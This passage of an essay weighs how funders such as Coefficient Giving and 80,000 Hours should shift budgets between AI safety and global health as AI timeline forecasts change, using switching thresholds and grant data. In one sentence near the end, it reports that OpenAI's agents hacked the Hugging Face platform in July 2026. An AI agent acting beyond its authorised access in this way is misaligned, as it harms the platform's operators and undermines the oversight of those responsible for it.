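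The causes of the fall are more worrying for a hedger than its size. Public hostility to AI and calls to slow it down may well grow as AI becomes more powerful, and both are bad for AI shares. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 147 points earlier, in September, after AI executives asked for slower development. If alarming progress tends to provoke a political reaction, AI shares could fall in the very situations the hedge is meant to cover.

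Other donors' holdings make this worse. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are needed most if AI goes badly, and that donors whose wealth is in AI companies would probably be poorer in that case. The post concedes that a fall in AI shares might instead mean that AI is less powerful than people expected. When those donors lose money, everyone else's money becomes more valuable, so *When to diversify* treats holding the same companies as other donors to one's cause as a major drawback. A funder like the imaginary one would have been more useful in November if its reserve had been in stable assets.

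### Adaptation pathways

A funder can also decide in advance what it will do when the evidence changes. Flood planners have the best-documented method for this. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method, designed for decisions under deep uncertainty, where planners can't agree on the probabilities. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that any measure may eventually reach a tipping point at which it no longer meets its objective, as a sea wall does when the water rises too high for it. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, showing where they can change from one to another. Their plan consists of the first steps, the later options, and the signals for switching between them.

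Moving funds between causes costs money, and the amount depends on earlier choices. Builders can raise a wall cheaply later if they give it strong foundations now. A funder can likewise make later changes cheaper by staggering its grants. If the imaginary funder's 57 million for health goes out in three-year grants and a third of them end each year, 19 million becomes available annually without any cancellations.

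London's flood defences follow such a plan. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to a rise of 2.7 metres, and it names ten indicators to monitor. The indicators are checked every five years and the plan is updated every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The first full update changed several dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out.

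| | Original plan | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Time needed to plan downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Choose what will replace or upgrade the Barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Favoured options for the Barrier | 2 | All still open |

The lead times are the most useful part for a funder, because a signal is useful only if it comes early enough to leave time for the response. The deadline for the downstream defences stayed at 2040, but planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035 because it takes longer than the agency had thought. The agency needs the new barrier arrangements to work by 2070, so it has to choose them thirty years earlier.

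AI is advancing fast enough that funders need to set thresholds for starting a programme surprisingly low. Suppose a safety programme takes 18 months to build and has to be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4.5 months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in April, it will double four times in those 18 months. The funder should therefore start building when AI can complete tasks of about 125 hours, or roughly three weeks' work.

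The comparison with flooding is limited because sea level rises slowly and anyone can measure it. Forecasters don't agree on how to measure AI progress, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates have moved by more than a year between one update and the next, so checks every five years would be too infrequent to be useful.

### A rule for the imaginary funder

The funder first defines a "short" timeline, for instance as one in which AI able to automate all white-collar work exists before the end of 2030. Three named people then separately estimate the probability of this every quarter, and the funder uses the median.

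The funder then sets its thresholds, starting from the earlier logarithmic split of 43 million for AI-risk work and 57 million for health. With the fixed moving cost from that example and a new split that lasts three years, moving money into AI-risk work is worthwhile when the funder's credence is above 47%. Once the funder has moved to equal shares, moving money back to health is worthwhile only below 26%. To allow for further revisions, the funder widens the gap to 55% and 20%, so it moves no money if its credence swings between 25% and 50%. Inside the gap, the funder loses at most the equivalent of about 2 million a year by having the wrong split.

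| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator's estimate of how much faster a leading company is improving its AI | 1.5 times the historical pace | Estimate the credence again within 30 days |
| Credence in short timelines | Rises to 35% | Hire a grantmaker and vet AI-risk proposals, but move no money |
| Credence in short timelines | Rises to 55% | Raise AI-risk spending to 51 million, using reserves and expiring health grants |
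| Credence in short timelines, after a move in | Falls to 20% | Cut AI-risk spending to 41 million as grants expire, with a year's notice |
| Share of the extra AI-risk money that staff can't place well | More than a quarter after six months | Stop the increase and return the rest to reserves |

The 35% threshold gives the funder lead time, which is also why Coefficient Giving has a team for short timelines. Suppose preparing costs the equivalent of 0.5 million and lets the funder move a year sooner. At a credence of 55%, a year with the old split wastes about 1.4 million, so preparing is worthwhile if the funder sees at least a 36% chance that its credence will reach 55%. For a funder with consistent beliefs, that chance can be at most 45% if its current credence is 25%, and at most 64% if it is 35%.

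METR's report would have triggered a new estimate. The resulting credence of 36% is enough to start preparing but not to move money, and the same is true of the 50% that the report would justify if taken at face value. A funder that adopted Lifland and colleagues' forecast outright would probably have passed 55% and moved 8 million. The funder therefore has to agree in advance whose forecasts its estimators will use and how much weight each gets. Otherwise, staff may favour whichever forecaster supports what they already wanted to do. The rule needs no waiting period to confirm a signal, because the estimators have already allowed for doubts about it. The table omits share prices because they can fall for reasons that have little to do with timelines, as they did in November.

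The thresholds also depend on the new split lasting three years. If the funder expects only one year of benefit, the threshold for moving in from the original split rises to 65% before any widening, so the funder should recalculate whenever its timeline changes a lot. Some events, such as an international agreement to pause AI development, will fit no row of the table, so the board should be able to override the rule if it records its reasons. The rule should also lapse after a year unless the board renews it, because the measures it uses may not last. The AI Futures Project, for example, changed its headline milestone twice in less than a year.

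## What funders and organisations did in 2025 and 2026

Few real funders publish a switching rule like the imaginary funder's, so outsiders have to infer how much a change in timelines affected their decisions from announcements and grant totals. Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours have the fullest public records. Both took short timelines more seriously from early 2025. Coefficient Giving then raised its spending on nearly every cause, while 80,000 Hours almost stopped producing new work unrelated to AI.

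### Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets

Coefficient Giving began spending more on AI safety for a reason that had little to do with AI timelines and would also have applied to a funder that expected AGI in 2050. According to Berger's letter as chief executive, better AI models had made experimental safety research easier by early 2025, and the field was now shorter of money and people than of promising research directions. The technical safety team invited proposals and gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

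Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update by the head of that work, gives two reasons for the expansion. The first is shorter timelines. Many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and the head of the work had moved the same way because of rapid progress, coding agents, daily use of AI and the AI companies' revenue. The second is that a wave of new donations may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years.

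| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the work in the first row, about as much as in all of 2025. Berger's warning in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 was far too cautious.

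Coefficient Giving also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Timelines alone justify only a little of this speed. If work has to finish before AI arrives, deciding two months sooner raises its expected value by about 4% if the chance of AI arriving is 20% a year, and by less than 1% if it is 5%. A funder could easily lose more than that by investigating grants much less carefully. The bigger gain is probably that each grantmaker can handle more grants, since Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

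It hedges across timelines by dividing the work between teams. Claire Zabel's team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while each of the other AI teams covers one subject and plans for both early and late arrival. The update describes the dates as uncertain and most of the work as worth doing even if timelines are long.

Coefficient Giving's early commitments are less risky than their size suggests. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving can reconsider both when the grants end. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, would be harder to reverse. But alignment research will still be useful if advanced AI arrives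 late, so a later forecast alone would not be a reason to want the money back.

A more serious risk is that the field can't use this much money well. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. If AI safety could grow by only half each year without waste, as in the earlier example, a lot of this money would do little good. Coefficient Giving replies that it still turns down many good proposals. So there are plenty of applicants, but it will take some years to learn what the funded projects achieve.

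### Four and a half billion dollars for global health

Over the same period, Coefficient Giving repeatedly raised its commitments to global health.

| Date | Commitment | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 | – |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 instead | More funding expected later |
| September 2026 | Faster spending across the whole health and wellbeing portfolio in 2026–27 | More funding expected later |
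| November 2026 | A further $3.5 billion for 2027–28 | Good Ventures' wish to spend faster |

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the most important reason for the July increase is that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in future. According to its models, global health funders do the most good when their combined spending is smooth, so that each year's best opportunities get funded. If others will give a lot later, funders with money now should spend it sooner. Grantees also need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

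AI progress is the second reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. It therefore wants to spend a fixed health budget faster when timelines shorten, in line with the spend-down formula. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health work, have different timelines but both backed the increase.

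The third reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. Coefficient Giving became more willing to agree to this because it expected more money.

All three are reasons to spend health money sooner, so the July decision provides almost no evidence about how a funder should split its budget across causes when timelines change.

Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell's recommendations partly by comparing funding bars. It converts its new health bar of 1,000x to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell was funding programmes down to 6 times that benchmark. GiveWell's least cost-effective grants were therefore doing about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's least cost-effective grants, and moving money to GiveWell would narrow the gap. Coefficient Giving had also used a 1,000x bar in 2022 and 2023, before raising it and then lowering it again.

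In July, Coefficient Giving called the extra money "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The next commitment came four months later. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. With the money for 2026, the total is $4.5 billion. Reid calls the reasoning "largely the same" as in July, but the wish of Good Ventures' founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, to spend faster has moved from the third reason to the first, and AI progress is no longer listed.

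Committing money is also quicker than spending it. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million, or just over a third of the $1 billion committed for the year. More grants may follow in December. The second reason for hurrying was to do good before AI arrives, and the money can't do that until it is spent.

### Money that may never arrive

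Much of the future funding depends on the value of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's September announcement, *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), treats the amount as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of extremely volatile assets, the share that donors will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to health and wellbeing. If each number could be half or double the best guess, the total could be anything from an eighth of the best guess to eight times as much.

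Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero, and it would rather act now and "course-correct later" than wait. But when returns diminish, the chance of a windfall doesn't cancel an equal chance of getting nothing, so a funder should save more for later. Suppose a funder has 2 billion to spend over two years in a field where nobody else gives anything in the first year. If other donors are certain to bring 1 billion in the second year, the funder should spend 1.5 billion in the first, so that the field gets 1.5 billion each year. If they are equally likely to bring 2 billion or nothing, the average is still 1 billion, but the funder should spend only about 1.22 billion in the first year with logarithmic returns, or about 1.28 billion with GiveWell's more slowly diminishing returns.

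If the funder expected no outside money, it would spend 1 billion a year. The uncertain windfall therefore justifies only about half as much extra early spending as a guaranteed one equal to its average size. A saved dollar does much more good if the new donors never appear, so it is worth keeping some money in case they don't. The need to build up grantees is a reason to spend more early, but a larger grantee is less useful if nobody can pay for it later.

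Part of Coefficient Giving's September plan limits its possible losses. It invited proposals for new health funds that other donors could later support. It offers $200,000 to $10 million over up to 24 months to develop an idea, and $10 million to $50 million or more over up to 36 months to funds that are ready to operate. If other donors' money doesn't come, it can let these grants expire, though the people it has encouraged to build organisations will bear much of the loss.

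AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company began trading in November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have actually given away their fortunes. In September, Berger had told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much money these donors would bring it.

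AI safety faces the problem, described earlier, of donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the example of Redwood Research, which is funded by philanthropic grants and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What a growing budget hides

Nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving had a larger budget in 2026. Spending on farm animal welfare grew significantly, and the money available for effective giving and careers nearly tripled. An organisation with a growing budget can act on short timelines without cutting anyone's funding.

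Coefficient Giving's funding totals are a poor guide to what it thinks of each cause. Its AI commitments in 2026 are likely to be nearly three times those of 2025, while its 2026 allocation to GiveWell is almost six times the amount it first announced. Its leaders had clearly become more worried about AI, though someone who looked only at those two figures might conclude the opposite.

This can happen to the imaginary funder in the earlier case, where returns diminish faster in AI-risk work than in health. With a 25% credence in short timelines and a budget of 100 million, the funder gives 40 million to AI-risk work. Its credence then doubles to 50% and its budget triples to 300 million.

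| Credence | Budget | AI-risk work | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 million | 40 million (40%) | 60 million |
| 25% | 300 million | 67 million (22%) | 233 million |
| 50% | 300 million | 86 million (29%) | 214 million |

AI-risk spending more than doubles, but more than half of the increase comes from the larger budget, and the AI share falls even though the funder has become much more worried. This matches Coefficient Giving's explanation of its own choice. It thinks returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell's grants than for its other health work, so its GiveWell allocation changes more when its bar changes.

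The growth also softened some criticism. After the July announcement, one critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that over ten years donations to AI, biosecurity or American democracy would do far more good than donations to global health. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had much more money to give and was raising budgets everywhere, and the critic became much less opposed. That change of mind was too quick, because even if Coefficient Giving cut nothing, it could have given the billion to another cause, and it still matters where an extra dollar would do the most good. A better defence is that AI safety couldn't yet have used another billion well, or that global health should get its own share under worldview diversification.

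Another critic expected the grant itself to be superb but worried about concentration. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are two of the largest institutions in effective altruism, and both now plan around the same volatile source of money. This critic thought people giving thousands should keep supporting GiveWell, while those giving millions might do better to build other organisations that could absorb future donations. The critic admitted to running a fund that might benefit from this advice, but the worry is sound, and Coefficient Giving itself wants the field to depend less on any single funder.

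### 80,000 Hours' bet on AGI

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, which it thought AI companies could plausibly develop by 2030. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had kept producing research and advice on many others. It now thought people had limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled, and it didn't have enough staff to cover AI safety well while also writing about every other cause.

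The organisation became much more selective about publishing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI. It planned to do little or no research into careers in causes unrelated to AI, and to do less work on building the effective altruism community. It kept its existing articles and podcasts online, though it might promote those on other causes less, and it went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. It continued to cover nuclear and biological risks where they affect how the AI transition goes.

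80,000 Hours cut work on other causes where it took staff time away from AI. It largely stopped commissioning articles on topics such as global health, because they take writers away from AI. Its job board kept listing jobs outside AI, with a higher bar, because listing them takes little time from finding jobs in AI. Any organisation with a fixed staff could choose what to cut in the same way, since keeping an old cause often takes little staff time for some activities and a lot for others.

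In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off and announced a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its strategy again. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as news about the likely course of AI or about its own ability to help, but didn't attach a number to any of them.

The main objection to the move came from a commenter called Rocky, who argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a multi-cause careers service with a trusted name and a high search ranking, and that smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AGI work under a new name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world would also need experts on nuclear weapons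 and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, which didn't convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. It said that narrowing the focus might lose some of its traditional audience and even reduce its influence on AI, but that staying broad would mean missing new audiences and presenting a view of the world it no longer held.

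The reply is convincing about staff time but weaker about the 80,000 Hours name. Readers had come to trust the organisation partly for help in comparing causes. It can't easily regain that reputation after using it to promote one cause, even if it keeps its old articles online.

Others objected to the lack of warning. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, the forum user BiologyTranslated accepted that the move might be justified but argued that a few months' notice would have let alternatives such as the careers adviser Probably Good prepare to fill the gap. BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity after browsing 80,000 Hours' list of problems, and doubted that a newcomer would now find the same route. One commenter questioned what notice would have achieved beyond softening the shock. Another called the announcement an honest statement of a focus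 on AI that had existed for years, and BiologyTranslated was partly persuaded.

Advance notice from 80,000 Hours would probably have helped other organisations more than it would have helped readers. A small careers service needs time to hire advisers when a larger one leaves the field. Even on a short timeline, giving a few months' warning would have done 80,000 Hours little harm, since it could have started the AGI work in the meantime.

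The early results are little evidence of whether the bet was right. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its content in 2025 as in the whole of 2024. Most of the growth came from a new video programme, which might have drawn as large an audience with videos about pandemics. Hours watched also don't measure how many people changed careers, or whether those who did had any good effect.

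### Keeping the strategy when the date moved

Until January 2026, the page describing 80,000 Hours' strategy referred to "AGI by 2030". The organisation has kept the strategy, but the page now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

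That could be a sound use of a no-change band, or the organisation could be defending a decision it had already made. One test is whether the new forecast would have led to a different choice in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 80,000 Hours once gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving in the following five years, and that it now puts those chances at 30% and 35%.

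A person who starts retraining for AI safety and finishes at the end of 2030 now has a 35% chance, up from 25%, of being ready before AGI arrives and useful within five years, so the value of advising them has risen by 40%. Advice about a health career that pays off at the end of 2030, and would lose all its value if AGI came first, gains only 17%, because the chance that AGI has not arrived by then rises from 60% to 70%. If the AI safety worker's skills would stay relevant however late AGI came, both kinds of advice would gain 17% and their ranking would not change.

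So the revision gave 80,000 Hours no reason to go back, and it didn't need a high threshold to justify staying, though it may have had reason to change its advice within AI, for instance by recommending longer training to more people.

The later date weakens one part of the original case. If there is more time, moving the whole organisation at once was less urgent, and the harm from leaving a gap in career advice for other causes looks larger by comparison. 80,000 Hours could have restored a little research on other careers without giving up its focus. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how well other advisers have filled the gap.

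The new wording is also harder to test than "by 2030", because the deadline implied by "within the next decade" moves forward for as long as the wording stays on the page. The footnote partly fixes this by naming 2035. An organisation that wants to show that its high threshold isn't inertia should also state in advance what evidence, by what date, would make it reopen the decision.

In its favour, 80,000 Hours announced the threshold before the forecast moved, so it didn't invent the rule to excuse its later choice. By November 2026, leading forecasters had moved their estimates earlier again. If 80,000 Hours had returned to its old strategy in January, it might have been preparing another reversal by the end of the year. Avoiding this was partly luck, since nobody could have known in January which way the next revision would go, but the argument from the value of advice doesn't depend on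 that luck.

### Organisations that stayed with their causes

GiveWell has grown very quickly without changing its cause. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025, had passed $400 million by mid-2026, and might reach or exceed $1 billion by the end of the year. Its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell attributes the growth in its grantmaking to those researchers, their experience, larger grants, urgent gaps left by cuts to foreign aid, and a lower funding threshold, which may have led to about $90 million in extra grants. It does not list AI timelines among the reasons. Like Coefficient Giving, it expects substantial new donations in the coming years.

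That is easier to defend for GiveWell than for a funder that chooses between causes. Much of what GiveWell funds, such as bed nets, loses little value when timelines shorten, and its donors have already chosen global health. They would gain little from an adviser that questioned that choice whenever a forecast changed. GiveWell's one switching rule is to tell donors if its funding reaches a level at which it thinks they have more effective options. That rule accounts for diminishing returns but not for timelines, so a donor who cares about AI has to compare the causes without GiveWell's help.

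Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money to charity, also supports several causes. In its *2025 Impact Report* (2026), chief executive Charlotte Monico expects an unpredictable decade and promises that the community's commitment to work on disease, climate change and catastrophic risk "will remain steadfast". To prepare for that unpredictability, Monico wants research and vetting done before donors are ready to give. Founders Pledge also plans to roughly triple its giving across all cause areas over five years. Having vetted projects in several causes lets donors who change their minds about AI move money quickly in either direction. But Monico's promise doesn't specify what would lead Founders Pledge to advise donors to move.

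Conrad, who funds alternatives to animal protein, gives the clearest account among animal welfare funders of why they stay in their field, despite being uneasy about it. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), Conrad estimates at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will arrive within one to six years. Yet Conrad doesn't expect many health or animal grantmakers to switch to AI, because they know their own fields and an AI funder would usually do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI non-profit. Conrad also mentions personal identity and organisational reasons.

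Expertise is a good reason for a grantmaker to stay in a field, but it doesn't justify keeping all the money there. A donor can send part of next year's budget to an AI funder while the animal specialists keep their jobs and manage a smaller budget. Identity explains why people stay in a field but doesn't justify staying. A commenter found it strange to adopt very short timelines and not reconsider working in another field. Conrad agreed, had been thinking about it for months, and acknowledged that the advice to stay and adapt might be a form of denial.

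The advice is still useful to people staying in their cause. Conrad suggests making more grants that would hold up if AI came soon, looking for projects that could suddenly become very valuable if science sped up, and following AI closely enough to notice a turning point. Mousa's call for proposals takes a similar approach within global health. An organisation can therefore adapt its work within a cause to changing timelines without deciding whether that cause should get fewer resources.

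### Judging a bet before the result

Nobody yet knows how these decisions will turn out, and the date transformative AI arrives won't be enough to judge whether they were wise. The imaginary funder was right to start a programme with a 40% chance of being useful, because the possible benefit was large enough, even though there was a 60% chance it would look like a waste of money. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, 80,000 Hours may have made the same kind of correct decision, or it may have been overconfident from the start.

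Looking at many organisations doesn't help much in judging whether it was wise to prepare for transformative AI, because their results all depend on the same event. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, every organisation that prepared for it will look wise at once, but that should count as only one success. GiveWell's grants are easier to learn from, since a vaccination programme in Congo can fail while a malaria campaign in Nigeria succeeds.

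A funder's published reasons also may not show what drove its decision. Coefficient Giving listed its reasons in a different order in November than in July. The order may never have mattered much, or the founders' wishes may have counted for more in July than the announcement implied. In either case, the ranking is not a good measure of how much weight another funder should give AI timelines in a health budget.

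Some assumptions behind these decisions will be tested much sooner. From spring 2027, when more of Anthropic's employees can sell or donate their shares, it will start to become clear how much of the expected money will arrive. By the end of 2028, GiveWell should have had time to place most of its $4.5 billion, and its funding threshold will show how far it had to lower its standards to do so. It will also be clear by then whether Resolution has hired its researchers or struggled to find them, and whether Probably Good and others have replaced 80,000 Hours' advice on other causes or left a gap. These results will help funders estimate how fast a field can grow, how reliable other donors are, and what happens to a cause after a large organisation leaves, all of which they have to judge before moving money, though the results won't show when transformative AI will arrive.
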